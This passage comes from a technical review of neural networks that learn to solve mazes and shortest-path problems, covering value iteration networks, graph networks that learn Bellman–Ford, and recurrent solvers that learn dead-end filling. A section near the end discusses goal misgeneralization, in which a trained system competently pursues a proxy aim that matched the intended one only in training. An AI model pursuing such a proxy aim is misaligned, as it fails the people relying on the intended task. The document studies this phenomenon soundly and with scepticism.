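It does show that a network can solve small mazes very well without a maximum or an array reserved for values. As in the VIN, some signal must still spread from the goal. With 150 numbers per cell, that signal could be a value, a distance, a direction or a mixture of these, and good routes alone aren't enough to determine which.

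### The cost of more iterations

Long paths need more iterations, but adding iterations can make training fail. In the mazes where the agent had to turn, Lee and colleagues' VIN with an 11 × 11 window fell from 87.9% with five iterations to 22.3% with twenty, and its training diverged with thirty.

In *Scaling Up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation*, Zhao, Xu and Wong (2022) describe this as a coupling between running the network and training it. Ordinary backpropagation must store the map from every iteration and then work back through all of them. Zhao and colleagues trained the VIN and two related networks on maps of up to 49 × 49 cells. As they raised the number of iterations, some networks diverged and others exceeded the available 11 gigabytes of memory.

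Their remedy uses the fact that value iteration converges. Let $f$ be one iteration and $\theta$ the network's weights. The settled map satisfies $V^* = f(V^*, \theta)$. Differentiating both sides and rearranging gives

$$\frac{\partial V^*}{\partial \theta} = \Bigl(I - \frac{\partial f}{\partial V}\Bigr)^{-1} \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the derivatives on the right are taken at $V^*$. This *implicit differentiation* needs only the final map, not the history that led to it.

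Suppose an agent stays in one cell forever and collects a reward $r$ at each step. Its value satisfies $v = r + 0.9v$ and settles at $10r$, so a small increase in $r$ raises the value by ten times as much. Backpropagation through the iterations computes this factor as the sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., which reaches only about 6.5 after ten iterations. The formula gives 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 directly.

Inverting the matrix for a whole map would take too much computation, so the method solves an equivalent equation by repeated approximation. The memory this takes doesn't grow with the number of forward iterations. But with plain iteration, each backward step carries the error only one cell further from the agent, because $f$ is local. Longer paths therefore still need more backward steps, even though the numbers of forward and backward steps can be set separately.

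The method also depends on the forward pass having nearly converged. After one sweep on the ring, both neighbours of the start have value 0, so the values don't identify the correct move for computing the derivative there. Zhao and colleagues saw performance drop when they used only about ten forward iterations. With more, their implicit versions trained stably where the originals sometimes diverged. They applied the same method to a modified GPPN with no maximum in its update, which suggests that the stability came from how they computed the derivatives rather than from a closer match to value iteration.

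Another approach is to shorten the path by planning on coarser maps, where each step covers more distance. *Cognitive Mapping and Planning for Visual Navigation* (Gupta, Tolani and colleagues, 2017) extended the hierarchical VIN's coarse-to-fine planning to several scales, for a robot that builds a map from its own camera images. With $l$ iterations at each of $k$ scales, the planner can handle goals up to $l2^k$ steps away in $lk$ iterations. Ten iterations at each of three scales would cover 80 steps in 30 iterations.

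Planning on a shrunken map makes the plan approximate. Shrinking can close a narrow doorway or open a thin wall, and the coarse values will then lead the agent the wrong way. These errors matter more in mazes than in buildings, because one cell in a maze can determine the whole route.

Gupta and colleagues tested the robot in simulations made from scans of a building that was not in the training data, with goals up to 32 steps away. Using colour images, the robot got within three steps of the goal in 80.0% of trials, compared with 69.5% for an LSTM agent without a map. A conventional system that built a geometric map and planned on it succeeded in 17.7% of a subset of the trials using colour images. With depth images, the conventional system succeeded in 90.7% and the learned system in 88.7%. Most of the learned system's advantage over the conventional one therefore seems to come from interpreting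 colour images, not from better planning.

### Five thousand layers

Wang and colleagues kept the full chain of iterations and made it trainable at far greater depth. Their Dynamic Transition VIN (DT-VIN) computes a separate set of kernels for each cell from the 3 × 3 patch of map around it, so a cell beside a wall can have different transitions from one in the open. With four internal actions, the layer that produces these kernels has only 324 weights.

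A softmax function then turns the kernel weights into positive numbers that behave like probabilities. Without it, training failed on every task because the error signal grew until the network's numbers overflowed. If the weights for each action sum to one, as transition probabilities do, the update has no discounting, so values need not shrink towards zero on long routes the way they would with a discount factor of 0.9.

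The other change was to measure the training error at intermediate layers as well as at the end. For a training route of $l$ steps, Wang and colleagues measured it at regular intervals from layer $l$ onwards. Short routes thus train the early layers directly, without sending the error back through thousands of later ones. The error isn't measured before layer $l$ because the goal's signal can't yet have reached the start.

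Two ablations support this reasoning. Removing the extra errors lowered the success rate, and applying them at every layer regardless of route length lowered it further. Depth was also not enough by itself, since performance fell sharply when Wang and colleagues kept the extra errors but gave every cell the same kernels.

The table gives success rates in percent by shortest-path length. Highway VIN, a 2024 predecessor from much the same group, has up to 300 layers.

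| Network | 35 × 35: 1–100 steps | 35 × 35: 100–200 | 35 × 35: 200–300 | 100 × 100: 1–600 | 100 × 100: 600–1,200 | 100 × 100: 1,200–1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIN | 68.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 45.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPPN | 95.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 75.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Highway VIN | 90.7 | 65.5 | 54.4 | 69.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DT-VIN | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 88.7 |

Wang and colleagues tried depths of up to 600 layers on the 35 × 35 mazes, twice the length of the longest paths. The VIN and the GPPN had enough iterations for the goal's signal to reach the start, yet they solved almost none of the routes over 100 steps. The training mazes contained many more short routes than long ones, and the two networks evidently did not learn an update that worked over long distances.

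The zeros for the largest mazes are weaker evidence. The other networks did best there with 600 layers, and 600 updates with a 3 × 3 window can't carry a signal much further than 600 cells. Wang and colleagues could not run the GPPN any deeper because of memory limits.

DT-VIN did best with 600 layers on the smaller mazes and 5,000 on the larger ones, so it benefited from two or three times as many layers as there were steps in the longest path. In exact value iteration with deterministic moves, the extra layers would have no effect. Here, the learned update may need several passes to settle a cell's value, or the extra layers may help training. The method takes a lot of computation to run, and training requires the length of the shortest path for every example, so another algorithm has to solve the mazes first.

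### Graph networks that learn Bellman–Ford

A high success rate, even over 1,800 steps, doesn't prove that a network has learned the right update. A theorem now comes close to providing that proof for graph neural networks, which work on any set of nodes joined by edges, not only on grids. Each node has a list of numbers, and each layer updates that list using the lists of neighbouring nodes.

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, studied networks that combine the neighbours' messages by taking the minimum:

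$$h_v^{(\ell)} = f^{\text{up}}\Bigl(\min_{u \in N(v)} f^{\text{agg}}\bigl(h_u^{(\ell-1)}, w_{uv}\bigr),\ h_v^{(\ell-1)}\Bigr).$$

Here $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge between nodes $u$ and $v$, and $f^{\text{agg}}$ and $f^{\text{up}}$ are small trained networks. The source node starts at 0 and all other nodes start at a very large number. If $f^{\text{agg}}$ adds its two inputs and $f^{\text{up}}$ returns the minimum unchanged, each layer performs one round of the Bellman–Ford algorithm. Because the edges have no direction, the source can also be treated as a goal, and the outputs are then the distances from each node to that goal.

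Many other functions could fit a finite set of examples. Nerem and colleagues rule them out with a training loss that penalizes complexity. The loss is the average error plus a small penalty, $\eta$, for every nonzero weight.

1. To compute $K$ rounds of Bellman–Ford, a network with $L$ layers, whose small networks have $m$ layers each, needs only $mL + mK + K$ nonzero weights.
2. A handful of small training graphs make any network with fewer weights inaccurate. On a single edge, for instance, the signal dies unless every layer of each $f^{\text{up}}$ has at least one nonzero weight. Another graph requires $K$ layers that use both the neighbour's number and the edge length.
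3. Bellman–Ford therefore achieves the lowest possible loss. A network whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of that minimum, with $\epsilon < \eta$, can't afford even one extra weight.
4. With so few weights, each working layer reduces to a minimum over scaled sums. Path graphs with long and short edges in different positions then fix the scales.

If the training graphs have $M$ reachable nodes in total and $\eta$ is below $1/\bigl(2M(mL+mK+K)\bigr)$, every output is within a fraction $M\epsilon$ of the true $K$-round distance. This holds on graphs of any size and shape, provided the edge lengths add up to less than the large starting number. At the minimum, where $\epsilon = 0$, the outputs exactly match those of Bellman–Ford. The internal numbers may still differ in scale, since one layer can multiply distances by a factor and the next can divide by it.

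The theorem guarantees that a network implements the algorithm if it reaches a low enough loss on the right examples, but not that training will reach that loss. A count of nonzero weights provides no useful gradient for training, so in their experiments Nerem and colleagues penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values instead. They trained a two-layer network on two rounds of Bellman–Ford, using small graphs, and tested it on graphs of up to 200 nodes. The average relative error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it.

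Applying the trained network three times in a row, to compute six rounds, increased the difference. On random graphs of 1,000 nodes, the error rose from 0.0035 to 0.0041 with the penalty and from 0.018 to 0.095 without it. An approximately correct update can seem accurate for two steps and then accumulate errors. This matters for any network that reaches distant cells by repeating an update, including maze solvers run for more iterations than in training.

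Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, replaced the count of nonzero weights with a penalty that gradient descent can use, and reduced the training set to $K+1$ path graphs. Their guarantee requires a network with exactly $K$ layers. The penalty and the edge lengths in the training set grow exponentially with $K$, so the basic form of the method is impractical for long paths. Wittig and colleagues also proved that a standard graph neural network can't approximate shortest-path distances unless the input marks the source.

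Evidence from inside such a network agrees with the theory. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network in the same way and searched its 18,240 internal connections for those that mattered. They used *attribution patching*, which uses derivatives to estimate how much the output would change if each connection carried the activations from a corrupted input. The search found ten connections, the number that the formula gives for $K = L = m = 2$. With only those ten, the network had a test error of 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578. Removing them raised the error to about 21,871.

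After about 1,000 passes through the training data, the full network already did well on large test graphs, but it relied on a much bigger circuit than the final one. The penalty trimmed this to the minimal ten-connection circuit by around pass 3,000. A network can therefore give nearly correct distances well before its internal workings take the simple form that the theorem describes.

He and colleagues then trained a network to output both each node's distance and whether the node was reachable from the source. They expected the second task to involve breadth-first search, and the network had a separate input for it. The network classified every node in the test set correctly, but its circuit for both tasks had only 11 connections, and the reachability output was −0.2927 times the internal distance plus 2.6463. The network therefore classified a node as reachable if its distance was below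 about 9 in the network's internal units. It would misclassify a reachable node at the end of a sufficiently long edge, but the test set, which had graphs of up to 200 nodes, did not reveal this error.

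## Recurrent convolutional maze solvers that learned to fill dead ends

Like the two-task network of He and colleagues, a well-known family of maze solvers scores well using a rule that fails elsewhere. These networks have no array reserved for values and no maximum over actions, and they learned only from pictures of mazes and their solutions. The best of them, trained on mazes of 9 × 9 cells, has solved an 801 × 801 maze. It appears to have learned something close to dead-end filling, which uses no values and doesn't begin at the goal.

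### The task and the first networks

Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues introduced the task in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) to compare recurrent networks with ordinary deep ones. The input is a colour image of a maze, with black walls, white open cells, and a red and a green square marking the two ends. The output is an image of the same size, with a 1 at every pixel on the path between the ends and a 0 everywhere else. An answer counts as correct only if every pixel is right.

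The mazes come from a random procedure that Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) describe in *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples*. A depth-first search over a square grid of nodes keeps just enough connections to join them all without forming a loop. Each node and each kept connection becomes an open cell, so 5 × 5 nodes give a 9 × 9 maze with 49 open cells. Exactly one path joins the red and green ends, and swapping their colors doesn't change the solution.

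The network's first convolutional layer turns the image into a list of numbers, or *features*, at each pixel. A block of four convolutional layers then updates the features repeatedly with the same weights, which makes this a *weight-tied recurrent network*. The last three layers turn the features into the output picture. Because every layer is convolutional, the trained network accepts a maze of any size, and the block can run for more iterations on a larger one.

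This block works on features that include both the start and the goal, unlike the repeated layers of a VIN, so a signal could begin at the start, at a wall or in a dead end as easily as at the goal.

*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), from the same research group, showed that such a network could learn on 9 × 9 mazes and then solve 13 × 13 mazes by running for longer. But too many iterations made its answers worse, an effect that Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) call *overthinking* in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. When they retrained the original design, it solved 85.6% of 13 × 13 mazes after about 40 iterations, then got worse as it kept running. It solved no 59 × 59 mazes.

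### Recall and progressive training

The original network receives the maze only once, before the first iteration. Everything that later iterations need must survive in the features, and small errors can build up over hundreds of updates. Bansal and colleagues therefore supplied the maze again at every step, a change they call *recall*. If $x$ is the input image, $\phi_k$ the features after $k$ iterations and $r$ the repeated block, the update becomes

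$$\phi_k = r([\phi_{k-1}, x]),$$

where the square brackets mean that the two sets of numbers are stacked together. An extra convolutional layer combines them before the block does its work.

Their other change was *progressive training*. The network first runs for a random number of iterations, $n$, which the training procedure leaves out when it calculates the weight updates. It then runs for $k$ more, also chosen at random, and is trained to output the solution at the end. If $n = 12$ and $k = 9$, the last nine iterations have to improve on the result of the first twelve. This discourages the block from learning steps that work only at a particular iteration number. Bansal and colleagues limited $n + k$ to 30 and combined the error from progressive training with the error after a full run of 30 iterations. For mazes, a weight of only 0.01 on the progressive error worked best.

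The table shows the highest percentage of mazes solved by networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes.

| Network | 13 × 13 | 59 × 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Same depth as 30 iterations, no repeated weights | 38.2 | 0 |
| Repeated block | 85.6 | 0 |
| Repeated block, progressive training | 86.1 | 0 |
| Repeated block, recall | 99.9 | 82.7 |
| Repeated block, recall and progressive training | 99.9 | 97.3 |

Recall accounts for most of the improvement. Progressive training adds little by itself, but combined with recall it raises scores on large mazes and makes them vary much less between training runs.

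The full version also solved 74 of 100 mazes of 201 × 201 cells. Of the 26 failures, 20 had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464. The 801 × 801 maze is a single example with no reported success rate. It took 20,000 iterations, or about 100,000 convolutional layers.

### Interfering after 50 iterations

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the network depended on its own earlier work. On 13 × 13 mazes, the full version needed about 22 iterations on average, so after 50 it had normally finished. At that point they made one of three changes:

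- They erased the features, setting them all to zero. The network rebuilt them from the input and solved the maze again.
- They replaced the features with those from a different maze. The network went back to the maze in its input and solved all the test mazes, taking about 29 iterations on average.
- They moved the two ends two steps closer together in the input. The network corrected its answer within a few iterations.

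Networks without recall could not recover from swapped features, since nothing but the features told them which maze to solve.

Value iteration would pass all three tests, because it converges to the right values from any starting values. So would many other calculations that converge to an answer determined by the input. The experiments show that the final answer doesn't depend on the features' earlier values, but they don't show how the network computes it.

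In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) turned the swapping experiment into a score. They call a network *path independent* if its features end up behaving in the same way wherever they started. For example, repeatedly replacing $x$ with $(x+1)/2$ is path independent because $x$ approaches 1 from any starting number, but repeatedly adding 1 is not. To compute the score, they run the network on two inputs, run it again on each input starting from the other's final features, and compare the directions of the old and new features. A score of 1 means that the directions match.

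On 13 × 13 mazes, a network with a score of 1.00 solved every maze, and another with a score of 0.32 solved 87%. Anil and colleagues then searched for starting features that would make each network fail. The second network's accuracy fell to zero, while the first still solved every maze.

Anil and colleagues' networks are *equilibrium models*, which solve for features $z^*$ that the repeated block leaves unchanged, so that $z^* = f(x, z^*)$. To encourage path independence, they started half the training examples from random features and varied the number of iterations. Most of the evidence that path independence improves performance on harder problems comes from a different task, computing running parities of bit strings. Encouraging path independence improved accuracy on longer strings, and penalising it reduced accuracy. The evidence for mazes is mainly correlational.

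### Dead-end filling, step by step

Dead-end filling treats the start and the goal as protected cells. In each pass, it closes every other open cell that has fewer than two open neighbours. It stops when a pass closes nothing, and the cells still open are its answer. If $o_k(s)$ is 1 when cell $s$ is open after $k$ passes and 0 otherwise, the rule for an unprotected cell is

$$o_{k+1}(s) = \begin{cases} o_k(s) & \text{if } \sum_{s' \in N(s)} o_k(s') \ge 2,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

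An example maze has a five-cell corridor, A to E, with the start at A and the goal at E. A side passage leaves the corridor at C. Its first cell, F, leads to a dead end, G, on one side and to a two-cell passage, H then I, on the other.

1. The first pass closes G and I, the two dead ends.
2. H now has only one open neighbour, F, so the second pass closes it. F stays open because it still had two open neighbours, C and H, when the pass began.
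3. The third pass closes F.
4. C still has B and D open on either side, so nothing more closes. The answer is A, B, C, D, E.

Information travels inward from the dead ends. Filling stops at a junction until all but one of its branches are filled, and it also stops on reaching the start or the goal. The start and goal are interchangeable and send out no information. No cell ever holds a distance or anything else that indicates the direction of the goal.

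The running times of dead-end filling and value propagation also depend on different features of the maze. A straight corridor of 100 cells with no side passages needs no filling, but value takes about 100 sweeps to travel along it. If the start is next to the goal but a 100-cell dead end branches off nearby, value reaches the start in one sweep, while dead-end filling needs 100 passes.

The position of the goal still affects cells far away. Moving the goal out of a long side passage lets the network fill that passage from its dead end to its mouth. A researcher who moved the goal and saw distant features change could easily mistake this filling for a signal from the goal.

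### Why loop-free mazes cannot separate the two algorithms

In a maze without loops, dead-end filling always leaves exactly the path from start to goal. The cells on that path stay open because each one between the ends has an open neighbour on either side. Every other cell eventually closes. If a cell off the path stayed open, it would have at least two open neighbours, so one could walk from it to an open cell farther from the path, then to another, and so on. Without loops, this walk would never revisit a cell, so it couldn't continue forever in a finite maze.

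Value iteration followed by greedy moves from the start draws the same path as dead-end filling, because each maze in the standard dataset, whatever its size, has only one route from start to goal. A network that learned either algorithm could therefore reach zero training error, and its success on 801 × 801 mazes would not show which one it had learned. The labels come from breadth-first search, but either algorithm would produce the same labels. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* points out that the network only has to find a path, not the shortest one.

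Dead-end filling and value iteration give different results on the ring of eight cells. Every cell in the ring has two open neighbours, so dead-end filling returns both the three-move and five-move routes, while value iteration picks the shorter one. If a wall replaces cell 1, cell 2 becomes a dead end and closes in the first pass, and the two algorithms agree again. Dead-end filling also leaves open any loop off the route, along with the corridor leading to it.

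### What the trained networks do

*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes 2023 work at the research organisation FAR AI. Its author trained Bansal and colleagues' network on 9 × 9 mazes, ran it on a 33 × 33 maze, and plotted the output at each of 40 iterations. Negative numbers appeared in dead ends and spread along the corridors, pausing at each junction until all but one branch had filled. The author worked out this rule from the plots before learning that it already had a name. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* also describes a recurrent convolutional solver that seemed to discard cells with one remaining neighbour, except the two endpoints.

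The FAR AI account differs from the textbook algorithm in that positive numbers spread from both ends of the maze while negative ones spread from the dead ends. So positive numbers may travel outward from the goal, but they would travel from the start in the same way, and they would mark a cell as on the path without measuring distance.

A positive signal could also help explain Bansal and colleagues' swapping experiment. Under the textbook rule, closed cells never reopen, so features left over from another maze could block the path permanently. The network recovered, so it must have some way to reopen cells. The experiment with the ends closer together is easier to explain. If the goal moves two steps back along the path, it leaves behind a two-cell dead end, which fills in two passes.

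These readings rest on a small number of pictures of loop-free mazes. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024), Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues ran a much larger test that included mazes with loops. They used the best maze solver of Bansal and colleagues, which they call DT-Net, and the best of Anil and colleagues, which they call PI-Net. Each has about 780,000 weights. To make loops, they generated a loop-free maze and then opened each remaining wall between neighbouring nodes with probability $p$. A 9 × 9 maze has 16 such walls, so even $p = 0.01$ puts a loop in roughly one maze in seven.

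DT-Net's accuracy fell rapidly as $p$ rose, and running it beyond 30 iterations didn't help. Its wrong answers kept the loops. Knutson and colleagues then ran the dead-end filling algorithm itself on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and values of $p$. DT-Net's output was identical to the algorithm's on 98.8% of them, including mazes where both were wrong.

The shared errors are more informative than agreement on loop-free mazes, where any two correct solvers give the same answer. On a maze with loops, a network could be wrong in an enormous number of ways, but DT-Net nearly always produced the wrong picture that dead-end filling predicts. This is strong evidence that DT-Net doesn't choose its path by comparing distances or values, because a solver that did so would drop the longer side of a loop. This evidence comes only from outputs, so it doesn't show whether some of the 128 features at each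 pixel also encode distance. Knutson and colleagues point to some supporting evidence about the intermediate steps in a 2023 paper by Schwarzschild and others.

PI-Net matched dead-end filling much less often, though the mismatches were usually small. On large mazes, or mazes with many loops, its output tended to be the same as that of dead-end filling but with a few segments missing. Path independence evidently doesn't prevent loops from causing these mismatches.

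### When the start is not a dead end

The start in every training maze was a dead end, with exactly one open neighbour. Knutson and colleagues removed this restriction while keeping the mazes free of loops. Dead-end filling would still solve all of them, because it never fills the start, however many neighbours the start has. Yet on 9 × 9 mazes, DT-Net's share of mazes solved fell from 1.00 to 0.72, and PI-Net's from 1.00 to 0.94.

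Accuracy fell further as the start gained more neighbours, but the failure rate stayed fairly stable as the mazes grew. The mistakes were often in the start cell or right beside it, although some outputs were missing large stretches of the path. Most of these failures look like a local fault in how the network handles the start, rather than an error that builds up along the route. The start had one opening in every training maze, so a rule that relied on this would have fitted them all.

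The fault also makes DT-Net treat the two ends of a maze differently, although the correct answer is the same whichever end is the start. Swapping the ends' colours can move the start from a dead end to a junction.

### Adding loops to the training mazes

One remedy is to include loops in the training data. Knutson and colleagues trained new copies of DT-Net, along with a simpler equilibrium model, IT-Net, on 9 × 9 mazes with different values of $p$. Raising $p$ from 0 to 0.01 caused a large jump in accuracy across their test mazes, especially for DT-Net. They thought the sudden jump might mean that the network had switched to a different class of algorithm.

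If so, the new algorithm did not scale to larger mazes. Networks trained on mazes with more loops did better overall but worse on mazes larger than those in training. DT-Net trained without loops, by contrast, solved much larger loop-free mazes perfectly. Given enough iterations, a correctly learned Bellman backup would have handled both loops and larger mazes. Knutson and colleagues could not match the new networks' answers to any algorithm, or find a clear pattern in which mazes the networks solved.

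On one maze whose shortest route had length 8, IT-Net drew a single valid route of length 11. Dead-end filling would have kept both routes, and value iteration would have drawn the shorter one. IT-Net handled loops better than the other networks when all were trained on mazes without loops, so a network's design has some influence on what it learns from ambiguous data. Much smaller networks can learn to handle loops with a map centred on the goal, but training on mazes with loops does not guarantee that a network will learn this.

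### Features that never settle

Bansal and colleagues attributed their network's stability to its features converging to a fixed point. Knutson and colleagues ran DT-Net for 3,400 iterations on loop-free mazes and examined the last 400. For 79 of 100 mazes of size 9 × 9, the features alternated between two states, and for only 15 had they settled at one. At each larger size up to 59 × 59, the features alternated between two states for at least 88 of 100 mazes and settled for none. In a few mazes, they alternated between two closed curves instead of two points.

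These oscillations did not appear to reduce accuracy. DT-Net solved all the test mazes with enough iterations, because its final layers mapped both states to the same output. PI-Net always settled at a fixed point but made mistakes on mazes larger than 59 × 59. Anil and colleagues had already found a maze solver that was about 99.98% accurate while its features cycled, which is why their definition of path independence requires only the same long-run behaviour, not a fixed point.

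A common stopping rule, which waits for the features to stop changing, might therefore never stop DT-Net. These continuing changes also complicate any comparison with value iteration, whose values converge. Some features could hold a stable map of values while others keep changing, so a researcher looking for values would have to check individual features as well as the total change.

Other researchers have tried to build in convergence. *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (2024) limits how much each iteration can magnify the difference between two sets of features. If every iteration shrinks such differences by a fixed proportion, all starting points lead to the same final state. The Bellman backup has this property when the discount factor is below 1. For example, with a factor of 0.9, two value maps that differ by at most 1 will differ by at most 0.9 after one sweep. In *DART*, Tran, Phung and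 colleagues (2026) note that progressive training alone does not always prevent overthinking in small versions of these networks. They still test maze solvers mainly on larger mazes. If those mazes are loop-free, a better score cannot show whether a network has moved closer to value iteration.

### Goal misgeneralization and the doubt about algorithms

Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failures on loops may be a case of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a trained system remains competent in new situations but pursues an aim that matched the intended one only during training. "Goal" here means the system's aim, not the goal cell. The description fits quite well, because in training, marking the shortest path and marking everything that isn't in a dead end always gave the same picture. When loops make the two differ, DT-Net still competently marks everything that isn't in a dead end.

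But the term also suggests that the network has an aim, and the evidence for that is thin. DT-Net learned to reproduce pictures, and the same failure can be described as learning a function that fits the training data but isn't the intended one. Talk of an aim would be more useful if the network could reach the same result by different means when something blocked the usual one. Its recovery from erased features doesn't show this, because any calculation that converges from arbitrary starting numbers would also recover. The description also doesn't fit the failures when the start isn't a dead end, since the correct path is the same under both aims and the network still gets it wrong.

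Those failures are also the main reason to doubt that DT-Net learned dead-end filling in full. Knutson and colleagues count a network as having learned an algorithm only if the algorithm is correct, interpretable and able to scale to harder problems. They conclude that DT-Net "partially" learned one, and they found no clear case among the many other networks they trained. Their conclusion about DT-Net seems fair, because its rule gives the same results as dead-end filling over a wide range of maze sizes and loops but has an exception at the start cell that no textbook version contains.

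## A 29-parameter network that needs distances from the goal

DT-Net has about 780,000 parameters and learned something close to dead-end filling. In *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026) got the same behaviour from a model with 18 parameters. This model solves every test maze in a benchmark where only one path joins the start and the goal, but none in a benchmark with loops. Adding a layer that spreads a signal from the goal, along with 11 more parameters, raises the score on mazes with loops to 99.9%. The layer follows one short equation, so the signal can be worked out exactly by hand.

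### An energy over cell states

The model, CRAM (Compact Reasoning Associative Memory), sets every cell to on, meaning part of the path, or off. Its *energy* is a single number that scores a whole answer:

$$E(x) = \sum_{\text{pairs } i,j} K_{ij}(x_i,x_j) + \sum_i B(x_i).$$

$K_{ij}$ is the penalty for cells $i$ and $j$ having those two states together, and $B$ is the penalty for a cell's own state. A cell shares penalties only with its eight surrounding cells. These penalties depend only on the cells' relative positions, so the same 18 numbers apply throughout every maze. Walls stay off, and the start and goal stay on.

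To solve a maze, the search picks a random cell whose other state would lower the energy, switches it, and repeats until no single switch lowers the energy. This can remove dead ends, as a simplified energy shows, in which each on cell adds 1.5 and each pair of adjacent on cells subtracts 1. An on cell with one on neighbour adds a net 0.5, so it switches off, while one with two on neighbours lowers the energy by 0.5 and stays on. Starting with every open cell on, the search removes dead ends one cell at a time until only the path is left, as CRAM's trained search also does.

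The search has to begin with every open cell on. In the simplified energy, a path of five cells has energy 5 × 1.5 − 4 = 3.5, while the start and goal alone have energy 3. Erasing the path would therefore lower the energy, and the search finds the path only because it gets stuck there, in a local minimum. Hoover and colleagues found the same in the trained model, where the empty board had lower energy than the solution in every development maze. So part of the algorithm is in the starting state, which the designers chose.

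CRAM also has a smooth version, in which each cell has a probability of being on and all the cells adjust together. Hoover and colleagues prove that the energy never rises in this version if time is continuous, but this doesn't guarantee that the network ends at a correct answer.

Training uses solved mazes and doesn't run the search. For one open cell at a time, it keeps all the other cells in their correct states and adjusts the costs to make that cell's correct state more probable. In a maze without loops, a path cell between the two ends has two neighbours on the path, and any other open cell has at most one. The examples therefore contain the rule for dead-end filling, although they show only finished paths. Training took 20 updates and 132 milliseconds on one GPU.

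### Two benchmarks

*Maze-Hard* has 1,000 training mazes and 1,000 test mazes of 30 × 30 cells, and its mazes contain loops. Each label marks one shortest path, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches that path exactly. But a maze usually has many shortest paths, and every training maze that Hoover and colleagues kept for development had at least 512. The label is the one that breadth-first search finds when it tries neighbours in the order down, left, right, up, so in most mazes this order determines which shortest path is the label.

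A solver that chose at random among 512 shortest paths would match the label about once in 512 attempts. Any model with a high score on Maze-Hard has therefore learned most of the tie-break as well as how to find short routes, and an answer marked wrong may still be a shortest path. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) introduces *Maze-Unique* to remove this ambiguity. It has the same number of mazes as Maze-Hard, and they are the same size, but each has only one solution.

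CRAM solved all 1,000 test mazes of Maze-Unique in each of three training runs, and no search needed more than 290 moves. It solved none of the mazes in Maze-Hard, because dead-end filling leaves loops open. Choosing one side of a loop requires comparing distances, and CRAM's energy cannot store a distance.

### A layer that adds up walks

Hoover and colleagues gave each open cell a second number, $z_i$, which the answer doesn't include. These numbers have an energy of their own:

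$$E_z = \sum_i \Bigl[\frac{m}{2} z_i^2 - \frac12 \sum_{j\in N(i)} z_i z_j\Bigr] - z_G.$$

$N(i)$ is the set of open cells next to $i$, $G$ is the goal, and $m$ is a learned number that must be greater than 4. The first term pulls every $z_i$ toward zero, the second rewards neighbours that are both large, and the third pushes up the goal alone. Following this energy downhill in steps of a suitable size gives the update

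$$z_i \leftarrow \frac{1}{m}\Bigl(\sum_{j \in N(i)} z_j + [i = G]\Bigr),$$

where the bracket is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Each cell adds up its neighbours' numbers and divides by $m$. A cell has at most four neighbours, so one update multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $4/m$. This is below 1, so the numbers settle to the same values from any start.

What they settle to follows from running the update from zero. After the first update only the goal has a nonzero number, $1/m$. The second passes $1/m^2$ to each of its neighbours, and the third passes $1/m^3$ to their neighbours, including the goal itself. Every contribution travels along a *walk*, a sequence of moves that may double back or pass the same cell twice, and loses a factor of $m$ at each move. In the end,

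$$z_i = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{w_k(i)}{m^{k+1}},$$

where $w_k(i)$ is the number of walks of exactly $k$ moves from cell $i$ to the goal. There are at most $4^k$ of them, so the sum is finite whenever $m$ is above 4.

The signal advances one cell per update, as in value iteration, so a cell $d$ moves from the goal first gets a nonzero number at update $d+1$. That number is too small at first because it doesn't yet include longer walks. On the open ring with $m = 5$, the start at cell 3 gets $1/5^4 = 0.0016$ at the fourth update, from the single walk of three moves. Two updates later, six walks of five moves add $6/5^6$, or about 0.0004. One of them goes the long way round the ring, and the other five go the short way but take one step back. The number settles near 0.00207.

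The sum can also be interpreted in terms of reward. If a walker moves to each open neighbour with probability $1/m$ and otherwise disappears, then starting from cell $i$ it will be at the goal $m z_i$ times on average. So $z$ measures what an agent would collect by wandering at random, whereas value is what it would collect by acting optimally.

### Climbing always reaches the goal

Take any cell other than the goal that has a path to it. Its settled number satisfies $m z_i = \sum_{j} z_j$, and the right-hand side is at most four times the largest neighbour's number. Therefore

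$$\max_{j \in N(i)} z_j \;\ge\; \frac{m}{4}\, z_i \;>\; z_i.$$

Every such cell has a neighbour with a higher number. An agent that always moves to its highest-numbered neighbour can't return to a cell it has left, because the number increases with every move. Since the maze is finite, the agent must eventually stop, and it can only stop at the goal.

The table compares the settled numbers on the open ring with those from a Bellman maximum whose values also shrink by a factor of 5 per move. In the last two rows, the goal's number is set to 1.

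| | 0 (goal) | 1 and 7 | 2 and 6 | 3 (start) and 5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, $m = 5$ | 0.2182 | 0.0455 | 0.00952 | 0.00207 | 0.00083 |
| Sum, relative to the goal | 1 | 0.2087 | 0.0436 | 0.0095 | 0.0038 |
| Maximum, factor 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.0016 |

With either map, the agent moves from the start to cell 2. The maps differ most at cell 4, where two equally short routes meet. The sum there is more than twice the maximum because it includes both routes instead of only one. If a wall replaces cell 1, cell 4's number becomes 24 times cell 2's, and the agent leaves the start in the other direction.

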